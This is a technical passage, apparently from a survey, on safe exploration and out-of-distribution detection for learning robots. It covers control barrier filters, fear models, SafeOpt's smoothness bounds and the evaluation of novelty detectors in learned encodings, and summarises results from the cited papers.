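| Filter | Average change, no penalty | Safe runs, no penalty | Average change, with penalty | Safe runs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 | 97% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Barrier | 1.3 | 97% | 1.1 | 100% |

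Nakamura and colleagues report that the barrier filter's overrides were 45% smaller than those of the switching filter with the same margin when the penalty was used, and 13% smaller when it was not. Much of this gap arises because the penalty made the switching filter's overrides larger. The overrides of the two barrier filters differed little, averaging 1.3 and 1.1, and with a looser setting, α = 0.7, both averaged 1.3.

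The results with a real robot arm are more striking. The arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, using camera images. Nakamura and colleagues had deliberately trained its ordinary policy on both safe and unsafe ways of grasping the bag. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting conditions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
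| Switching, with penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, no penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, with penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter and the barrier filter without the penalty prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead and completed no more lifts than before. Only the barrier filter with the penalty steered it towards a safe grasp. With it, success rose from 0% to 100% at starts where the policy always chose an unsafe grasp, and from 15% to 40% where the policy chose between several grasps. No filter interfered at starts where the policy was already safe. Sixty trials without a spill are encouraging, but they are also consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

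Smoothness was only part of the cause. Nakamura and colleagues also trained the safety critic on actions drawn half from the safety policy and half from the ordinary one, because a critic trained only on careful actions poorly estimates the risk of careless ones. In a separate lifting test, a version without this mixture spilled sweets in 20% of trials, even though it used the gradient penalty.

The LatentCBF paper states that the method has no formal safety guarantee, because the encoding, the model of what happens next and the safety critic are all learned approximations. The method also works only for failures that the camera can see. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into states unlike those in the ordinary policy's training data, where the policy couldn't finish the task. The paper suggests adding uncertainty estimates.

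### Labels that begin before the failure

Designers can also change what the network predicts. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) gave an early example in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They had noticed that agents using deep Q-networks, a standard learning method, kept returning to catastrophes. Once an agent has avoided a catastrophe for long enough, its recent memory no longer contains examples of it, and the policy can drift back.

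Their remedy is a "fear model", a separate network that predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the program labels the k states before it 1 and the earlier states of that attempt 0. It stores the two groups separately, so the agent never loses its examples of danger. The program then subtracts the predicted chance, multiplied by a constant λ, from the agent's learning target.

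Lipton and colleagues found that if k is too small, the fear model signals danger only when catastrophe is already inevitable. For example, a delivery robot that moves at 1.4 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.98 m to stop. If it takes ten steps per second, setting k = 5 gives a label of 1 only to states within 0.7 m of the edge, where the robot can no longer stop. With k = 20, the labels begin 2.8 m before the edge, which leaves enough room to brake.

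These labels don't always make the estimate smooth. If the world has no randomness and the robot always behaves the same way, the label still jumps from 0 to 1, but k steps earlier. The prediction changes gradually when similar states only sometimes lead to a catastrophe. A discounted target, like the feasibility score of Cen and colleagues, declines gradually even without randomness.

The fear model's output isn't a true probability either. Training draws half of its examples from the danger group, although such states are rare. If they make up 1% of the stored states, a state with a true 5% chance of catastrophe gets a score of about 0.84. The score still ranks states correctly, but it exaggerates small risks and rises much more steeply than the probability does. A designer has to correct for the sampling before comparing the score with a risk limit.

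Fear can also lower reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share δ of its time in danger states, Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λδ. With λ = 0.5, that limit is 0.005 when δ = 0.01, but 0.15 for a robot whose route keeps it near stairs 30% of the time. In their Atari experiments, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the fear model raised the reward in *Seaquest* and *Asteroids* and reduced catastrophes in *Asteroids*.

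### Smoothing over a real jump

If the true risk jumps, a smooth estimate has to be wrong on at least one side of the jump. In the X-ray example, sending a patient home had a risk of 0.02 for spots up to 3 mm and 0.30 for larger ones. If a designer allows the estimate to change by at most 0.1 per millimetre, the rise of 0.28 has to spread over at least 2.8 mm.

The designer can choose where to put this ramp. The table shows what happens if the program sends patients home only when estimated risk is below 0.05 or 0.20.

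| Ramp | Estimate at 3 mm | Errors with a limit of 0.05 | Errors with a limit of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 3.0 mm | 0.30 | False alarms from 0.5 to 3.0 mm | False alarms from 2.0 to 3.0 mm |
| 1.6 to 4.4 mm | 0.16 | False alarms from 1.9 to 3.0 mm | Missed danger from 3.0 to 3.4 mm |
| 3.0 to 5.8 mm | 0.02 | Missed danger from 3.0 to 3.3 mm | Missed danger from 3.0 to 4.8 mm |

The middle ramp has a worst-case error of 0.14, the smallest possible for any estimate that obeys the cap. The first ramp is the safest for a cautious agent because it never understates the risk, but using it makes the program raise a false alarm for most small spots.

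Ordinary training tends to place the ramp where it understates the risk. If most spots in the data are smaller than 3 mm, errors below the threshold count more often, so minimising the average squared error moves the ramp towards larger sizes. A designer can counter this by giving more weight to errors that understate the risk. Raising the cap shortens the ramp but removes the early warning that smoothing was meant to provide.

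### How far one safe trial reaches

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that assumes the unknown function is smooth and uses this to decide what to try next. It usually searches over settings, such as the parameters of a robot's controller, rather than states. It aims to find the best setting without ever trying one whose result falls below a safety threshold h. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

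The algorithm starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe. It then repeats these steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives each setting a predicted result and a standard deviation.
2. It computes a lower bound for each setting, which is the prediction minus β standard deviations.
3. If a safe setting's lower bound exceeds h by a margin m, it marks every setting within a distance of m/L as safe too.
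4. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe settings, and tries the most uncertain of them.

The radius m/L follows directly from the smoothness inequality, like the 3 cm limit on the landing.

Now suppose engineers are tuning a robot's top speed and measuring how far from the stairs it stops. At 0.5 metres per second, it stops at least 0.3 metres short. If each extra metre per second reduces that distance by at most 1.5 metres, L is 1.5 and the engineers can safely try speeds up to 0.7 metres per second.

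To see how a wrong L affects the trials, suppose the true slope is exactly 1.5, the measurements are perfect and the engineers always try the fastest certified speed. With L = 3, each trial uses up only half of the remaining margin. With L = 15, it takes 22 trials to use up 90% of the initial margin. With L = 0.75, the first trial is at 0.9 metres per second, and the robot ends up 0.3 metres past the edge.

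### The kernel as an encoding

A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a function k(a, a′) that specifies how closely the results of two settings should be related. The kernel does the job that an encoding does elsewhere, because it determines which settings count as near. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, make this explicit by using the distance

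d(a, a′) = √[ k(a, a) + k(a′, a′) − 2k(a, a′) ].

Each kernel also comes with a family of functions and a norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more, as measured by that kernel. If a function's norm is at most B, its values at two settings a and a′ differ by at most B × d(a, a′), so B has the same role as L.

The squared exponential, a common kernel, measures nearness relative to a length scale. Two settings 0.1 length scales apart have a kernel distance of about 0.1. The distance is 0.89 at one length scale and 1.41 at three, close to the maximum of √2. If the designer makes the length scale four times too long, nearby settings appear four times closer than they should. Unless B grows to match, the algorithm gives results from one setting too much weight as evidence about another.

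### What happens when the assumed bound is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee requires a β that depends on B. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as β = 2 or β = 3, and so lost the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) finds that most algorithms of this kind still fix β by hand.

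Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. Where β came from a norm bound, they set the permitted chance of a safety violation to 1%. A final score of 0% is the safety threshold, and 100% is the best possible result.

| Version | Searches that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final score |
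|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, violations averaged less than 1% across functions, but on one function the algorithm failed in more than 13% of runs. A designer usually has only one real system and can't tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one, so a low average doesn't show that the algorithm will be as safe as intended on that system.

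Doubling B prevented violations but left two-thirds of the searches stuck at the start. Even the correct value of B stopped almost a third of them. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different algorithm. With too little data early on, that algorithm overestimated the Lipschitz constant and progressed slowly, and in some tests its safe region never reached the true boundary.

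Fiedler and colleagues report that a length scale four times too long also caused violations, in 12.57% of runs overall but only 9.43% for the worst function. The two figures can't both be right, since the worst function's violation rate can't be below the average, but both are far above 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the correct length scale barely changed performance.

### Where a trustworthy bound could come from

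Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, the last entry in the table, as an alternative. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose promising settings, but determines which settings are safe from only two numbers, L and a limit E on the measurement error. If a setting gives a measured result y, every setting within a distance of (y − E − h)/L is safe. The proof takes two lines and involves no probability. Because the safety rule doesn't use the kernel, a badly chosen kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

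However, Fiedler and colleagues gave both algorithms a nearly exact L, which they computed from the known test functions and increased by 10%, so the comparison doesn't show how LoSBO performs when L is wrong. A later summary by Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), says that engineers can derive L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, but that nobody can yet derive a norm bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. L for the robot's top speed follows from how hard it can brake, but no such formula exists for a learned encoding with hundreds of coordinates. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, warns that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial in practice.

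Estimating the bound from data is difficult because the measurements that would reveal a steep drop are dangerous to take. Tokmak and colleagues try to get around this by generating many random functions that agree with the safe results so far, computing each function's norm, and setting B near the largest of these norms. They also divide the settings into smaller regions with separate bounds, so that a steep region doesn't restrict the search everywhere. They tested the method on robot simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright.

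The safety proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. That distribution depends partly on settings the designer chooses, including how strongly the random functions may vary between the measured points. Even if the function has been nearly flat across every safe trial so far, the designer still has to decide how steep a drop the algorithm should allow for.

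## Recognising unfamiliar states in a learned encoding

A cautious agent extends what it knows to nearby states, so it also has to recognise when a state is far from every state it knows. Plaut and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies the distance to the nearest stored state. Engineers instead have to build a program, called a detector, that scores how unfamiliar a state is. Most detectors measure distance in a learned encoding.

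### Measuring distance to the nearest neighbours

The standard detector works as follows:

1. Encode the states the agent has learned from and store the results, usually after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.
2. Encode the new state.
3. Find the k nearest stored encodings and average their distances from the new one.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, flag the state as unfamiliar.

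If k is 3 and the nearest encodings are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 away, the score is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the state counts as familiar. Designers often choose the threshold so that a set share, such as 95%, of familiar states kept out of the memory score below it.

Averaging over several neighbours stops one stray recording from making everything around it look familiar. Unlike the mentor algorithm, the standard detector ignores which action the agent proposes.

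### Grading a detector

Researchers often grade detectors on how well their scores predict failure, usually with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and two successes score 0.5 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, a perfect one gets 1, and one that tends to rate successes as more unfamiliar than failures gets less than 0.5.

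A detector with an AUROC that seems good can still miss many failures or raise many false alarms. The next table assumes that the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Failures caught if 10% of successes raise an alarm | Successes that raise an alarm if 95% of failures are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 25% | 85% |
| 0.82 | 51% | 64% |
| 0.94 | 82% | 29% |
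| 0.99 | 98% | 5% |

Failure is also an imperfect test of unfamiliarity. A robot can fail in familiar states and succeed in unfamiliar ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar states wouldn't reach an AUROC of 1 when predicting failure.

### Ignoring detail and noticing novelty

An encoding generalises well if it drops features that have never mattered, but a new hazard may be visible only in those features. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a building during a dry summer. Sunlight makes the floor shine at some hours, but this never affects how the robot brakes, so training removes shine from the encoding, as intended. In winter, people carry in snow, and the only visible sign of meltwater on the landing is that the floor shines. The wet landing gets the same encoding as the dry one, so the detector classifies it as familiar.

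Behavioural distances have the same weakness, since they put two states at distance zero if the difference between them has never affected costs or later states.

Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent could succeed by running right and ignoring the coin. In the test, the coin was somewhere else, and the agent could ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had already made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. A detector that measures distance in such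 an encoding cannot detect that the coin has moved.

The shine on the floor varied during training and had no effect, which gave the robot misleading evidence that it could ignore shine. The coin never moved during training, so the agent had no evidence about what a moved coin would mean. An encoding could in principle discard details that have varied harmlessly and keep those that have never varied. That would make the moved coin recognisable as unfamiliar, but not the meltwater. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this kind of encoding, because a detail that never varies has no effect on the training loss, and whether the encoding keeps it is largely an accident.

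### Feature collapse and two-sided bounds

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs onto the encodings of familiar ones. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose encodings feed into a Gaussian process, the statistical model that SafeOpt uses. A Gaussian process should assign high uncertainty to inputs far from its training data. They found that unconstrained training pushes faraway inputs onto the encodings of training examples, so the model assigns low uncertainty to inputs unlike any in the training data.

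Their remedy was to bound distances in the encoding from below as well as above. For every pair of inputs x and x′, the encoder should approximately satisfy

a × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(encoding of x, encoding of x′) ≤ b × distance(x, x′),

where a and b are positive constants. The upper bound is ordinary Lipschitz continuity and stops the encoding from jumping. The lower bound stops different inputs from landing on the same point.

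Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) had used the same idea in SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. Each layer of their network adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between those inputs, with c below 1, the layer multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These bounds multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the network may shrink one distance to a thousandth of its size and stretch another 58-fold, so the guarantee is loose even when it holds.

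SNGP and similar methods were attractive because they need only one network, while an ensemble needs several. Postels, Segu and colleagues later found, in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), that such methods detected unfamiliar images well but gave poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates when conditions shifted.

The bounds pose a deeper difficulty for a cautious agent because they depend on distances between inputs, which for a camera are differences in pixel values. In the earlier driving example, repainting a black car white moved the image by 20. With a = 0.1, the encoding has to keep the black and white cars at least 2 apart, although their colour is irrelevant. If clean glass and open air differ by only 0.1 in pixel values, then with b = 10 the encoding can put them at most 1 apart. A repainted car therefore has to register as more novel than a sheet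 of glass in the robot's path.

A short encoding also can't satisfy a lower bound over the full range of images, because any continuous function that maps million-number images to ten numbers gives some different images the same encoding. The bound might hold on the thin surface where familiar images lie, but unfamiliar images can lie off it. If the designer keeps all the coordinates instead, the agent has to ask for help far too often.

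### How a planner lost the signal

A designer can also prevent collapse without using raw distances, by requiring the encodings to be well spread out. Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) show in *ATLAS* that this isn't enough. They studied LeWM, a model that encodes each camera image as 192 numbers and predicts how actions will change them. It plans by comparing many action sequences and picking the one whose predicted encoding is closest to that of a goal image. LeWM's training pushes its encodings towards a bell-curve distribution, which stops them from all landing on one point.

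This controls the overall shape but not which states are neighbours. Suppose three states have the encodings −1, 0 and 1. If the second and third swap encodings, the set of encodings stays the same, but the first state's nearest neighbour changes from the second to the third.

Fang and colleagues stored 1,500 training images and applied a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 50 at several depths of the network. They ran the planner for 200 episodes on each of three simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, moving between two rooms, and moving a cube with a robot arm. For comparison, they applied the same detector to the simulator's record of the true state. The table shows how well each score predicted failure.

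| AUROC for failure | Block | Rooms | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM: image features | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| LeWM: planning encoding | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LeWM: true state | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| ATLAS: planning encoding | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| ATLAS: true state | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

In LeWM, distance in the planning encoding was no better than guessing at recognising unfamiliar states. It scored 0.44, which is within the range that chance alone would produce in 200 episodes. The information was lost in the final transformation, whose inputs still scored between 0.71 and 0.79.

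ATLAS adds a training term to preserve the distances between states in the image features. For each batch, the program computes the distance between every pair of states in both encodings, divides each set of distances by its average, and penalises the squared differences between the two sets. This restored most of the lost signal. Fang and colleagues judge the result by how close it comes to the true-state score, because that score measures how far unfamiliarity explains the failures. The true-state scores differed between the two models because the new planner failed in different episodes.

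The test provides little evidence about early warning, because each episode's score comes from its last three steps, by which time the planner may already have gone wrong. True-state distance is also an imperfect oracle, because it weights all the standardised coordinates equally, regardless of how steeply risk changes along each. On the rooms task, it predicted failure less well than LeWM's image features did.

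The new training also improved planning, raising success from 45% to 51% on the block task, from 58% to 74% in the rooms and from 48% to 51% with the cube. But ATLAS also changes the rule that spreads the encodings out, and in the rooms that change alone raised success to 74%. The improvement there is therefore weak evidence that restoring the distances helps planning.

Fang and colleagues also split the episodes in half by how far the true states on the route were from the training data. In the rooms, LeWM succeeded in 75% of the more familiar half and 41% of the less familiar half. Another planner, whose encoder had trained on about 142 million outside images, succeeded in about 98% of both. States far from the task's data can therefore still be easy for an agent with a better encoder.

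### Predicting a robot's failures

Tests with two robot arms were harder, because real objects slip. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) compared five detectors on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, using two sets of simulated tasks and two real tasks: pulling the lid off a pen and unplugging an Ethernet cable. The nearest-neighbour detectors used k = 10.

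| Detector | Whole attempt, average | Single moment, average | Pen lid, whole attempt | Ethernet, whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, vision features | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbours, after the language model | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance, vision features | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| VAE likelihood | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Spread of proposed actions | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

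The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell curve to the stored encodings and measures how far a new encoding is from the mean, relative to the spread in each direction. The VAE detector estimates how probable the features are under a model of the training data. The last detector draws 16 actions from the policy for the same observation and measures how much they vary.

Nearest neighbours in the vision features did best on average. Further processing of the same image in the language model removed most of the signal, and on one set of simulated tasks it reversed the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.31. As with LeWM, the features that predicted failure came from an earlier stage than the ones closest to the choice of action. A designer could therefore let the agent act on one encoding and check for novelty in another. This eases the conflict between ignoring detail and noticing it, although the check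 works only if the earlier features encode the hazard.

The score for a whole attempt overstates how useful the detector is while the robot is moving, because the program can average over the entire attempt, including the moments after the failure. At a single moment, the average AUROC was only 0.67. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the early frames of failed and successful attempts often look alike. Scores also drifted upwards during successful attempts, since robots end up in more varied positions than they start from. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to raise more false alarms late in a task.

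In one of the two real tasks, failure is easy to see on camera because the cable is still plugged in. In the other, the failures were mostly correct grasps of a pen lid that slipped under load, and the best of the five detectors scored only 0.59 when judging single moments. O'Mahoney and Havoutis then used the vision-feature distance as a penalty when retraining the robot. On the cable task, success rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 72% when the training signal recorded only success, failure and time taken. On the pen lid, the two signals gave 52% and 48%, a difference too small to be conclusive in 50 attempts.

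Some simulated changes, such as a new arrangement of objects or a reworded instruction, kept the image close to the training data but altered the correct behaviour. With rearranged objects, success fell from 78% to 64% after retraining, whichever signal the researchers used. They suspect that neither signal could distinguish success from failure early enough in these cases. The vision features place such states too close to the training data. Lighting changes have the opposite problem, because they move the image far from the training data without making the task harder.

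### Familiar failures

A detector's output also depends on what its memory contains. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to restock crisps in a replica of a supermarket. Their detector fits several bell curves to the stored encodings and measures the distance to the nearest one, so it accepts more than one correct way of doing the task. They argue for measuring distance in the policy's own encoder because it compresses whatever the robot can ignore, so a distant state is one the robot will probably mishandle. This is the optimistic side of the conflict, and they give no detection scores to support it. The encoder also receives only the robot's joint positions and similar readings, so a person standing in front of the shelf wouldn't change the score unless the robot's posture changed too.

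The robot's success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round of learning from its own attempts, then fell to 22% after a second. These figures are rough because each version made 50 attempts. The detector showed the robot moving away from the human demonstrations, which helped Sala Sisó and colleagues explain the decline. But the robot's states remained well within the combined human and robot data, and 75 of the robot's 116 recorded attempts were failures. A state can therefore be familiar because the robot has often failed there, for example by dropping bags.

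The mentor algorithm avoids this by storing only states where the mentor showed what to do. A designer who builds a memory from ordinary logs has to remove the failures first, or store them separately as known dangers.

### Distance or disagreement

Another way to recognise unfamiliar states is to train an ensemble, in which several networks learn the same prediction task from different random samples of the data. The networks agree where the data determine the answer, and their predictions tend to differ elsewhere. The variance of the predictions is used as the unfamiliarity score. Unlike a distance-based score, it gives little weight to a coordinate that hardly affects the predictions.

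The spread of proposed actions in the robot-arm tests doesn't measure this, because all 16 actions came from a single policy, which can propose nearly the same wrong action every time.

Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, compared distance and disagreement directly. Their agent learns from recordings of related tasks, such as walking with different body masses, and an encoder turns a batch of recorded steps into a code for the task. They tested the agent on tasks outside the training range. For walking, body mass was 0.66 to 1.52 times normal in training, and 0.44 to 0.53 or 1.95 to 2.25 times normal in the unfamiliar tasks.

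They expected the codes of unfamiliar tasks to lie farther from the centre of the training codes, and checked this in four environments:

| Environment | What varies | Distance from the centre, unfamiliar ÷ training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Vel | Target speed | 1.24 |
| Ant-Goal | Target position | 1.19 |
| Ant-Dir | Target direction | 1.08 |
| Walker-Mass | Body mass | 0.87 |

In Walker-Mass, the unfamiliar tasks were nearer the centre than the training tasks, so a detector based on distance from the centre would, on average, have ranked them as more familiar. A nearest-neighbour detector might do better. If the training codes form a ring, a code in the empty middle is close to the centre but far from every training code.

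Disagreement worked better than distance from the centre. In Ant-Dir, all ten unfamiliar tasks had higher disagreement scores than any of the 20 training tasks. Jeong and colleagues also compared both scores with how badly an agent without their method did on each task, relative to an expert. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.55 for disagreement and −0.02 for distance from the centre. In Hopper-Friction, where the grip of the floor varies, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.05.

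Disagreement still distinguished unfamiliar tasks from training tasks after more training. In Hopper-Friction, it fell by a factor of seven to eight on the training tasks as the networks learned, and it ended up about 28 times as high on the unfamiliar tasks as on the training tasks.

The comparison covers whole simulated tasks, each summarised from many steps, and designers changed one physical quantity or goal at a time. A robot on a landing has to judge a single state, which may differ in a way nobody thought to simulate. Distance from the centre is also a weaker baseline than distance to the nearest neighbours.

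An ensemble whose members share an encoder can't detect differences that the encoder discards. If a wet landing and a dry one get the same encoding, each network makes the same prediction for both, so the networks disagree by the same amount. The humanoid project may have had this problem. It tried an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen encoder to predict how well an attempt would go, on a scale from −1 to 0. The networks' predictions had an average standard deviation of only 0.009, although the robot failed more often than it succeeded. Separate encoders would help if they kept different details, but if they all train on data from the same dry summer, they may all discard the shine of a wet landing.

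### Acting on the warning

Once a detector raises an alarm, the agent can ask for help, as in CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for deciding when to ask in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. The agent has to learn when to hand over control in new environments without practising with the expert. This is realistic because a company usually can't have an expert stand by throughout training, but the agent then has to set its threshold for asking without knowing which requests would have been worthwhile.

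When nobody is available to help, the agent can try to avoid unfamiliar states. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) take this approach in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Like LatentCBF, their filter works in a learned encoding. They observe that such filters can confidently classify an unfamiliar, risky state as safe, so theirs adds the learned world model's uncertainty to the state and treats very uncertain predictions as failures. Because the safety value accounts for future failures, the robot turns back before it reaches the unfamiliar region. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter detected potentially unsafe situations in advance and proposed safe, familiar actions.

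They set the uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction, a way of choosing a cut-off from held-out data. For example, a designer who wants at most 5% false alarms could collect uncertainty scores from 99 familiar transitions and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new transition of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. But the calculation doesn't limit how many dangerous, unfamiliar transitions fall below the threshold, and those matter most for safety.

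### The gap between detectors and exact distances

The mentor algorithm's guarantee depends on every distance being right. AUROC averages over pairs of failures and successes, so a detector can score 0.99 and still place one fatal state at the same point as a safe one.

A rough calculation shows how much risk imperfect detection could add. With one coordinate and a million steps, the earlier settings allowed about 32 prediction errors. Suppose all of them happen in unfamiliar states. An agent with exact distances asks for help each time, so the errors add no risk. An agent whose detector misses half of those states makes 16 uncorrected errors. If each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 44% chance of avoiding one. In the robot-arm tests, the best average AUROC for whole attempts was 0.82, which implies missing about half if the agent may raise false alarms on 10%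 of its successes.

Fang and colleagues prove that if every distance in the planning encoding, after scaling, is within some error of the corresponding distance in the image features, then every nearest-neighbour score is within the same error. But training controls the average error, not the largest. For a pool of 128 states with a typical error of 1% of the average distance, their bound on the largest error is 128 times as big, or 1.28 times the average distance. A state at the average distance could then appear to be at distance zero. The image features are also a learned encoding, so even a perfect copy of their distances would include their mistakes.
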